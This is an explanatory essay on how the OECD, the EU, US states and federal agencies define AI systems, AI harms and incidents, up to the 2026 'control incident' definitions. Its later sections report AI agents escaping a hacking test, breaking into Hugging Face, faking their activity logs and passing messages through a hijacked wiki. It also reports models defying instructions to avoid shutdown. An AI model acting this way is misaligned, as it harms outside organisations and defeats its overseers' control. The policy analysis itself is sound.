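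In its 2024 explanation, the OECD adds that somebody always starts the development of a system, so its objectives can be traced back to a person. But it also accepts that engineers may not know which objectives a model has picked up from its training data. Both statements can be true, but they support different answers when a regulator has to decide whom to blame. The OECD deliberately left liability out of the definition. The definition settled what is covered, which is one of the four parts that a regulator needs.

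The words about adaptiveness matter in practice because, if a system keeps learning after release, its pre-release safety tests may no longer be valid, and the developer would have to give assurances about every future version.

A broad description seems to last longer than a narrow one. Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, recalls that China issued rules on "deep synthesis" services, its term for software that makes synthetic media, on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared. The Chinese authorities then had to write new rules for "generative AI", which took effect in August 2023. The OECD, by contrast, needed to change only a few phrases after four and a half years.

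### The same words in European law

The European Commission's proposal for an AI Act, in April 2021, defined AI partly by a list of programming techniques. In June 2023, the European Parliament moved close to the OECD's wording (Karathanasis, 2023, *Defining AI Systems*). The OECD announced a revised definition on 8 November, during the final negotiations on the Act. According to the OECD, its members updated the definition ahead of a wider review of their AI principles, partly to align it with the rules that the EU and Japan were writing. The EU's negotiators then adopted most of the new text.

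The definition began to apply on 2 February 2025, and the European Commission published a first version of its guidance four days later. The final version, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), followed on 29 July. It divides the definition into seven elements, of which inference does the most to distinguish AI systems from other software. A system infers if it works out how to produce its output, using methods such as machine learning, instead of only carrying out rules that people have written.

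A standard spreadsheet is not an AI system. It adds up a column because a programmer wrote a rule for adding and a user asked for the total. It would count as an AI system if the manufacturer built in an AI assistant that suggests forecasts.

A typical spam filter is an AI system under the Act's definition. Its developers train it on e-mails that people have labelled as spam or not spam, and it finds the features that separate the two. A filter that only blocks words on a handwritten list would probably fall outside the definition. A trained filter need not keep learning after release, because the definition states only that a system "may" be adaptive.

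A chatbot based on a language model is also clearly an AI system. Its model learned by predicting the next piece of text, it writes answers that nobody specified in advance, and those answers count as "content".

Being classed as an AI system under the EU's AI Act imposes few duties by itself. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements. A spam filter, for example, has none. A chatbot's provider must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine. If an employer uses a similar system to rank job applicants, the Act classes it as high-risk and requires much more, including risk management and human oversight.

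A shared definition has not ended all disagreement about which systems count as AI. The OECD uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an example of an AI system that reasons with rules engineers gave it. The Commission excludes chess programs that search ahead and score positions by fixed rules, much as Deep Blue did. This difference hardly matters, since chess computers hurt nobody. The Commission's exclusion of some systems built around linear and logistic regression, two long-established statistical methods, matters more. Many lenders score applicants with logistic regression, and the Act lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses, so it is unclear how far the exclusion reaches. A regression fitted to biased lending records can discriminate just as a newer system can. The OECD similarly warns that a simple system may still carry risk.

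### Four accounts of the harm

If a hospital gave its patients a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, officials in Europe and North America would all call it an AI system, but they would worry about different things.

An official concerned with discrimination and rights would ask whether the chatbot serves some patients worse than others. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives an example from Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia: translation software turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". Human rights bodies, data protection authorities and civil rights agencies tend to see harm this way. The Council of Europe based an AI treaty on this view. It opened for signature in September 2024, more than eight years after the White House warning. The treaty repeats the OECD's definition of an AI system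 almost word for word and addresses harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But it lets each country decide how to deal with private companies, which make most AI systems.

A product-safety regulator would ask whether a chatbot gives anyone dangerous advice and whether the manufacturer tested it before sale. The European Commission started from this view, modelling the AI Act on EU rules for goods such as toys and medical devices. Lawmakers added protection for fundamental rights.

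The catastrophic account is less about the hospital using an AI system than about the underlying model. The concern is that somebody could use the model to design a pathogen or break into a power company, or that it could act against its developers' instructions in a way that nobody could stop. Many AI researchers hold this view, as do the government institutes that test advanced models. The leading AI companies have also accepted it in part, some more readily than others.

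National security officials would ask who built the model, whether a hostile government could read the patients' questions, and whether their own country was falling behind. This view has dominated in Washington since President Trump returned to office in January 2025. It is also the hardest view to write into a common text, because governments usually exempt themselves. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the UN General Assembly barred its panel from discussing military AI.

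Accounts of AI harm as discrimination, misuse or loss of control can all be true at once. They compete because they imply different causes, and so different people to restrain. In terms of Deborah Stone's four causal stories, discrimination is usually inadvertent and misuse is intentional. Loss of control fits none of the four well. The closest is the mechanical story, but in loss of control the machine does not do what people direct it to do.

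### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a joint statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The declaration came less than six months after Altman's testimony.

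The countries agreed that the most capable general-purpose models, which they called "frontier" AI, posed particular risks, including deliberate misuse and loss of control. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepted that these models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also mentioned bias, privacy and human rights, so supporters of either account could sign.

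Countries agreed on the Bletchley Declaration quickly in large part because of what they left out. They set no level at which a risk became unacceptable, and each country could classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. The declaration gave developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety but stated no duties. It also defined frontier models loosely, as those that match or exceed "today's most advanced models". If "today's" is read literally as November 2023, the definition now includes a great many ordinary models.

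Governments tried to fill the largest gap at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers from more than two dozen countries agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risk before they met again, and sixteen companies promised to set their own. Most of the companies did so. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Governments have still not agreed on common thresholds.

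By the Paris summit in February 2025 the subject had changed, and each host was, reasonably enough, focusing on its own problems. Neuillé points out that President Macron had renamed the "AI Safety Summit" the "AI Action Summit", which suited governments seeking a competitive edge. About sixty governments, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government complained that the text said too little about national security. India called the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, the "AI Impact Summit", and its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, tied safety to inclusion and to fair access to data and computing power.

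### The institutes change their names

Britain and the United States both announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to study risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

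A new name is weak evidence by itself because a minister can easily change it. Here the governments also changed the stated task, both towards harms that soldiers, spies and police officers already recognised. Britain dropped discrimination from its institute's remit, and the United States also dropped the word "safety". But the governments had not abandoned the catastrophic account. Much of what the British institute calls security it had previously called safety, and it provides the secretariat for an international report that has a section on loss of control.

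This fits the pattern in the earlier cases, where regulators agreed sooner on harms with a familiar mechanism. Officials have decades of experience with weapons and hacking, but also with discrimination law, so familiarity cannot be the whole explanation. A change of government in Washington probably mattered more.

### Two panels of scientists

The Bletchley countries also asked for a shared scientific assessment, hoping that governments might agree on the facts even if they could not agree on rules. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, chairs it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than a hundred experts contributed to the second, and 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations each nominated an adviser. The 29 countries included China but not the United States.

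Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups:

- malicious use, which covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons
- malfunctions, which cover unreliable systems and loss of control
- systemic risks, which cover effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions

The International AI Safety Reports describe how much evidence there is for each risk. They found criminals already using AI in cyberattacks, but judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for a true loss of control. They do not recommend policies or say how much risk is too much. They also describe an "evidence dilemma", which restates Collingridge's dilemma with better data.

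The second edition covers less than the first, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier. It leaves the wider harms to others, including the new UN panel, which the General Assembly created in 2025. The panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations, 2026). Its two chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

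The panel's preliminary report came out in July 2026, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva. Its members, who include Chinese, Russian and American scientists, describe AI systems much as the OECD does, but add "actions" to the list of outputs. Their list of harms is much longer than the one in Bengio's other report. It includes fake sexual images, chatbots that reinforce users' delusions, the loss of small languages, damage to the environment, and the concentration of wealth and power in a few firms and countries. They also warn of catastrophic misuse and of systems that violate their instructions. They report a "broad consensus" but do not rank the harms or prescribe policies, and they found too little evidence to draw conclusions about AI's effect on jobs or how much it helps people make biological weapons.

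The two reports are probably partly a sensible division of labour and partly, less comfortably, a way for governments to settle an argument over priorities by giving each side its own document. Bengio is in charge of both, which should at least keep them from contradicting each other.

The United Nations has planned a second meeting of governments for New York in May 2027, but bodies other than the panel could also serve as a common forum. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes six weeks in mid-2026 in which the G7 invited AI executives to join its leaders in France, all 193 UN members met in Geneva, and China prepared its own conference in Shanghai, where it is setting up the proposed World AI Cooperation Organization.

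### "Systemic risk" in the European Union

The EU has gone furthest in turning the catastrophic account into rules. During the final negotiations on the AI Act, lawmakers added a category for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Act classifies the most capable of these as having "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk that arises from a model's most advanced capabilities, can spread widely, and could seriously affect health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

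That description would be hard to apply, so lawmakers added a numerical threshold. According to Modulos, a company that sells compliance software, the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations (a one followed by 25 zeros). The developer must then test the model, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

The number of calculations is easy to check, but it measures computing effort, not harm. A model that needs less computing power may be as dangerous as a larger one, and a large model may be harmless. The United Nations panel argues that evaluators should assess the whole system in use, including its tools and users, rather than the model alone. But a regulator can count calculations before a release, while nobody can observe the harm until afterwards.

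A code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and published in July 2025, names the harms. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four systemic risks:

1. help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
2. loss of control
3. cyberattacks
4. harmful manipulation of people

Companies that sign the code must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. An early draft had put large-scale discrimination on the compulsory list, and its removal upset civil rights groups. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, but Meta refused.

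The code defines what is covered, what counts as harm and which company is responsible. It does not set the most important threshold, the level of acceptable risk. Each company sets its own levels and has to justify them to the Commission's AI Office. American state laws have since used other thresholds.

The term "systemic risk" also has more than one meaning. Bengio and colleagues use it for the effects of widespread AI use, such as lost jobs, and say in a footnote that the EU defines it differently. The EU counts a cyberattack as a systemic risk, while their report classes it as "malicious use". Two officials could therefore agree that systemic risk is the most urgent problem in AI but mean entirely different problems.

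### Whether the Act defines a problem

Some critics think the EU regulated AI before it had worked out what the problem was. Tomić and Štimac (2025), in *Pinning Down an Octopus*, argue that the Act's definition of an AI system mainly gives officials jurisdiction over AI without specifying what they should look for. They attribute this to lawmakers' difficulty in understanding the technology and the EU's habit of reaching agreement through abstract words.

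Their title refers to the octopus, which changes colour and shape but always has one head, three hearts and eight limbs. They want regulators to concentrate on the parts of AI that are equally constant, which are the decision model, the data and the interface, and they identify nine issues within these. They also worry that the Act gives too little attention to products outside the high-risk category, such as consumer software trained on biased data.

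The European Commission guidelines provide most of a reply to Tomić and Štimac. The definition of AI only determines whether the Act can apply, and its lists of banned practices and high-risk uses set out the harms. An inspector who finds software that ranks job applicants does not need a theory of AI to know that the employer's supplier was required to document it, test it and arrange for human oversight. Tomić and Štimac accept that the Act is progress and that governments normally define problems in several rounds.

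The reply is good as far as the lists go, but a list of uses is not quite an account of harm. An inspector can learn from it that hiring software deserves attention, but not how much unequal treatment is too much. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which sets out the Act's definitions, explains "risk" as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but the Act never defines harm. When somebody invents a use on neither list, officials will have to start the argument again. The critics are therefore right about the gap, although their own remedy, like the Act, begins by describing the technology.

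### Incidents and hazards

Regulators can test a definition of harm by trying to count cases. The OECD started on this in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT appeared, with informal workshops that ran until October. In January 2023 it set up an expert group, whose four chairs came from the European Commission, the White House, the US standards agency NIST and a Slovenian research institute. The group drew on a review of more than thirty frameworks from other fields. Governments approved its definitions in March 2024, and *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) published them that May, 22 months after the first workshop.

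An "AI incident" is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates human rights or certain other legal rights, or harms property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, including a near miss.

Suppose the hospital's chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the right dose. The event is a hazard if a nurse notices in time, and an incident if the patient takes the pills and falls ill. If the patient dies, it is a "serious" incident, a narrower category that also covers serious harm of the other kinds.

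The basic definition sets no minimum level of harm. It counts damage to a company's reputation as harm to property, so a chatbot that only embarrasses a hospital could cause an incident. Perset and Aranda left the meaning of "serious" for later discussion and accepted that each jurisdiction may define it differently. This flexibility made agreement easier, but it also means two countries could report very different totals from the same events.

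The EU had drawn on the OECD's definition of an AI system, and Perset and Aranda in turn based the OECD's text partly on the draft AI Act's definition of a "serious incident". But the EU counts any breach of the EU laws that protect fundamental rights, whereas the OECD requires a serious one. The OECD also includes serious harm to communities, which the EU leaves out.

In February 2025, 31 months after the first workshop, the OECD published a form for reporting incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes how the group collected 88 possible questions from four existing schemes, kept those that appeared in at least three, and added a few that supplied essential details. The form has 29 questions, of which only seven are compulsory. The OECD wanted governments to agree on the form before they built their own reporting systems,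 because changing those systems afterwards would cost more. The form does not replace any national scheme, and no government has to use it.

The OECD has based its own figures on a monitor that collects incidents from news reports. This is a quick way to start, but it misses incidents that journalists don't cover, such as discrimination by a hiring program that nobody has written about.

| What governments had to define | Starting date | First common text | First common use |
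|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | May 2016 | May 2019 (36 months) | February 2025 (105 months), in the EU |
| Discrimination and other harm to rights | May 2016 | June 2024 (97 months), in the EU | February 2025 (105 months), in the EU, for banned practices only |
| Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | May 2023 | November 2023 (6 months), without a threshold | None by mid-2026 |
| AI incident | July 2022 | May 2024 (22 months) | None by mid-2026 |

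The starting date for incidents is when the OECD began work, because nobody issued a separate warning about them. The six-month figure for catastrophic harm is the least comparable in the table, because the Bletchley countries named the harm but did not define it precisely enough for two regulators to reach the same decision on a case.

The OECD's terms are harder to apply when an AI system breaks its instructions but nobody is hurt. The UN panel reports that systems in laboratory tests have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Under the OECD's definitions, such an event is at most a hazard, and only if an official thinks it could plausibly lead to one of the four harms. The EU's definition of a serious incident, which requires actual harm or a breach of rights, would not cover it. In July 2026, companies began to disclose similar cases that occurred outside the laboratory.

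## AI incidents since July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for download, announced that an intruder had broken into its systems and carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. By 21 July OpenAI had disclosed that the intruder was a group of its own AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals by taking actions such as running programs or using websites. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but only inside a test.

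KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking. It switched off the filters that normally make them refuse requests and confined them to an isolated part of its network. The models found a way onto the internet, reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to the test.

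The scale of the attack became clearer in late August, when the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents had found a message board where agents left one another notes, and that about 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their own activity logs.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said that their models had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that many researchers at the companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. Governments had been warning about loss of control since the Bletchley summit of 2023, and they could now test their definitions on real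 cases.

### California's threshold

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of that office, told legislators that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold".

The statute, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

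1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour do not count.

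A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did both, so California's legislators had described this kind of event quite accurately in 2025. But they set the threshold for harm so high that the first real example fell far below it. Nobody died, and the known damage was far less than a billion dollars.

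Snow's answer is easy to follow for the parts of the definition that depend on death, injury or catastrophe, but harder for the part about deception. The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only deception, and only in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI was testing hacking, so KQED's report that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation is too broad. Agents that fake their own logs look a good deal like models deceiving their developer. Competent officials could still disagree about whether the episode showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

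The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This is reasonable, because an office that received reports of every minor breach would have trouble finding the important ones. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, complained at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. If the threshold is so high that no report is due, the state learns nothing when a company doesn't file one.

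According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, large developers must also send the office periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state may therefore learn that a company considers its unreleased models risky, but not that one of them has escaped.

The breach revived debate in Sacramento over SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It was stricter than SB 53, which Wiener also wrote, and would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener, who was running for Congress when the breach came to light, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered it. OpenAI had opposed both bills, but in August it asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). In September,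 Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed.

### The same events under four sets of rules

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) points out that California's SB 53 was the model for similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it close to SB 53. Both new laws take effect at the start of 2027, so neither applied to the events of 2026, but testing them against those events shows what they would cover.

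In a later, much milder case, an AI agent filed practice visa forms on a live government website. Officials could have ended up processing applications from people who did not exist.

| Rules | Harm that triggers the strictest duties | What a developer must report | Hugging Face breach | Practice visa forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Death or injury from lost control or tampering with weights, harm from a catastrophe, or dangerous deception of the developer | No, according to the state | No |
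| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Close to California's | Close to California's | Probably not | Probably not |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | Probably not | Probably not |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The same harms and, under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches | Disputed | Probably not |

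The states differ more on reporting deadlines and audits than on what counts as a reportable incident. New York gives developers 72 hours to report, while California gives them 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor might discover an escape that the company did not have to report. A shorter deadline would not have helped in the Hugging Face incident, because a deadline starts only when a reportable event has happened.

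European rules have lower thresholds than SB 53. They apply to models trained with about 10^25 calculations, compared with 10^26 under SB 53, and a serious incident can affect one person rather than fifty.

### What Europe was told

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Makers of high-risk products, such as hiring software, report under Article 73. The European Commission (2025) set out this division in draft guidance on Article 73, and hoped to keep Article 73 reporting in line with the OECD's incident framework. The code of practice, which OpenAI signed, adds deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report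 on the hijacked German wiki*.

A break-in at another company fits the code's description of a cybersecurity breach. The dispute is about whether the duty to report applies to a model that customers cannot yet use. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an unreleased internal research model. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters notes that Article 2(8) of the Act exempts testing before a product goes on the market, and that the Article 55 duty relates to market access. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

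Herbosch's worry about the future seems right whichever of them is right about July. Companies often find their most capable models hardest to control before release, when they know least about them. A duty that begins at release would not cover that period, which is when agents did their most striking things this summer.

The Commission has confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI about another incident. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, leaving roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered it, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm. The Commission would not say when it received the report, though the date matters because the legal test is whether OpenAI reported without undue delay. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI said the industry has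 no established standard for disclosing this sort of behaviour.

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) reports, citing a Commission spokesperson, that OpenAI had filed no official report on a third incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. It adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to require a report.

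OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities about the Hugging Face incident. In October Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) adds that the office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. By 6 December the Commission was assessing their replies. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales.

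Within a few months, the same company faced no duty to report in California, a disputed duty in Brussels, and a formal report on the least damaging incident.

### The October definitions

On 16 October 2026, the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and protects military networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, published definitions for AI incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* is voluntary. It refers throughout to "super intelligence" or "SI", which is now the US government's term for AI and does not imply that a system is cleverer than people.

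The central term is "SI control incident". Its definition is a single long sentence, and nearly every phrase settles something:

- *"An occurrence in which one or more SI agents"*. One agent is enough. The definition covers systems that act on their surroundings, so a chatbot that merely gives bad medical advice falls outside it.
- *"takes significant"*. Trivial lapses do not count. The agencies give no scale for significance.
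- *"uninstructed actions"*. Neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to do it.
- *"that compromise"*. The agent has to weaken or get round a limit. Trying and failing is not enough.
- *"explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures"*. An unwritten limit counts too, so a developer need not have forbidden every bad thing an agent might think of.
- *"imposed by the operator"*. The limits that matter are those of whoever runs the agent.
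- *"to define the intended task scope or to ensure human oversight"*. The limits may concern what the agent is supposed to do, or people's ability to watch and stop it.

The Hugging Face agents meet every part of this definition. They breached the scope of their task by leaving the test, and they interfered with oversight by faking logs. OpenAI had instructed them to hack but not to hack Hugging Face.

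The term "uninstructed" can give surprising results. For example, a criminal might hide a command in a web page, and an agent that reads the page might obey it and send the criminal a customer's files. The agencies treat that action as instructed because an adversary directed it, so the hidden command does not count as the primary cause of a control incident, even though the customer has lost the files.

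Whether the visa form submissions count as a control incident depends on the same word. If a tester mistook the live site for a copy and told the agent to submit the forms there, the agent followed instructions and there was no control incident. If the tester told it to practise and it went to the real site by itself, there probably was one. The agencies' examples include unauthorised interactions with outside parties. They also include cases in which an agent exploits a weakness that somebody created by mistake, so a developer cannot escape the definition merely by admitting to such a mistake. An operator could still argue that one visa form was not significant.

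A "near-miss" is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. An agent that tries to reach the internet and is stopped by a working barrier would usually be an example. The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm, whereas a near-miss is an event that could have led to a loss of control, even if that loss of control would have hurt no one.

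### How a control incident differs from a cyber incident

The agencies print the new definition beside NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident. NIST's definition covers events that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system without lawful authority, as well as breaches of law or security policy. An AI system is the source of a control incident, while a computer system or its data is the target of a cybersecurity incident.

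An event can be one, the other or both:

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal steals passwords from a bank | No | Yes |
| An agent breaks into another company without instructions | Yes | Yes |
| An agent moves a robot arm it has no permission to use | Yes | Not necessarily |
| An agent spends its operator's money without permission | Yes | Not necessarily |

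The agencies state that the uninstructed actions "may or may not affect an external party" and can occur while a company is developing, testing or using an agent. This removes the requirements that someone was injured and that the model was released, which caused most of the trouble in California and Europe.

There is a good argument for a definition that doesn't require outside harm. Whether an escaped agent does damage depends largely on what it happens to find. An agent that reaches an abandoned wiki has passed the same barriers as one that reaches a hospital. If regulators counted only the hospital case, they would learn about the faulty barrier too late. The drawback is a much larger number of events, many of them harmless, and the definition doesn't help regulators decide which ones deserve attention. Severity scores are supposed to do that, but for now the agencies leave each organisation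 to work out its own, and list common scores among areas for future work.

The agencies have settled three of the four parts of a definition: the thing covered (agents), the harm (loss of control, with or without damage outside) and, for practical purposes, who must act first (the operator). They have not settled the fourth part, the threshold, which they describe with one undefined adjective.

The agencies may also interpret their joint text differently. In a press release on 20 October, the NSA (2026) described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The joint text does not require real-world impacts. A press release is weak evidence of policy, but an analyst who relied on this one would leave out blocked or harmless escapes that an analyst at NIST would count.

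### The workshop in May

On 14 May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face disclosure, NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents. A White House plan of July 2025 had prompted the workshop, which drew more than 400 participants from government, industry and universities. They discussed attacks on AI systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

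*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (NIST, 2026), one of the slide sets presented, distinguishes the continuing exchange of knowledge among companies, researchers and governments from formal notification to an authority that a qualifying event has occurred, which people tend to confuse. Only formal notification needs a sharp definition, because someone must decide which events qualify. Slides by In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, sort AI failures into intentional ones, such as poisoned data, and unintentional ones, such as unauthorised decisions. The October definition draws a similar line by excluding actions that an attacker directed.

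The summer's events pushed officials toward the definitions much more than the workshop did, and the workshop's report came out on 2 November, after the definitions. But the participants had identified gaps that the October document addresses, including guidance for model developers and the collection of evidence. They had also found that the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users were unclear, a problem that remains. NIST was already working on the subject when the breach came.

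Even earlier, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposed a stricter rule. Before releasing a frontier system, a company would write a "national security case", an argument that the system is safe. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would be an incident, and the company would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. If a company had claimed that its test environment was secure, the first agent to escape would have triggered a report. This threshold is much clearer than "significant", but it depends on what the company chooses to claim, so a cautious company that claimed little would have little to report. The proposal was also written for systems headed for public release.

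### Paris and the wider world

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration on AI safety and security in Paris. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. They include both the victim of the July breach and the company responsible for it.

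The list does not include the United States, China, India, Germany or the European Union as an institution. It also leaves out Google and Meta, both of which had disclosed escapes of their own.

The signatories agreed that it was valuable to strengthen "existing reporting arrangements to align on incident classification" and to share timely information about serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and other early signs of serious harm. Companies and governments could share this information with each other or among themselves. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a new body or procedure for cooperation would help and how much it should cover.

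The term "AI control incidents" may be spreading quickly. Three and a half weeks after the US agencies published their definition, nine governments used nearly the same term without defining it. The United States was not a signatory. A shared definition may follow, but the Bletchley countries also named a harm and have yet to agree on a threshold for it.

Two other efforts aim at the same problem. Singapore, which did not sign in Paris, has proposed a pilot scheme for handling AI incidents across borders. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A channel lets officials contact each other quickly but does not define which incidents they should report, and two governments that suspect each other of spying have an obvious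 reason to define those incidents narrowly.

AI agents that escape from a laboratory in California can reach a server in Germany in seconds, as they did in the spring. For German officials to respond, somebody has to decide that the event is serious enough to report to them. At present, the company, the state of California and the AI Office would each use a different rule to decide.

### Which dates governments have reached

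| Control incidents | First alarm | First common text | First common use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among US agencies | July 2026 | October 2026 (3 months) | None by early December 2026 |
| Between countries | July 2026 | None by early December 2026 | None by early December 2026 |

Governments have reached the stage of first alarm, and US agencies have also agreed on a first common text. Nobody has reached first common use, because no two public bodies have yet used the October definition to decide a real case.

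Three months is very fast, but the agencies took 41 months counting from Sam Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023, which served as the alarm for loss of control generally. The July date suits the narrower question of escapes that have actually happened. The three agencies also belong to one government, and their text does not require companies to report anything. OpenAI or Anthropic could usefully apply the definition to every test from tomorrow, but that would not count as common use here, for the same reason that DNA companies' screening did not.

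### Victims, voluntary reports and lawsuits

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the October guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance does define an escape from the operator's point of view. Hugging Face could see that something was attacking it, but it could not have known whether the attacker was acting on instructions or whose limits it had broken. So a victim cannot tell that it has suffered a control incident until the company that lost control says so.

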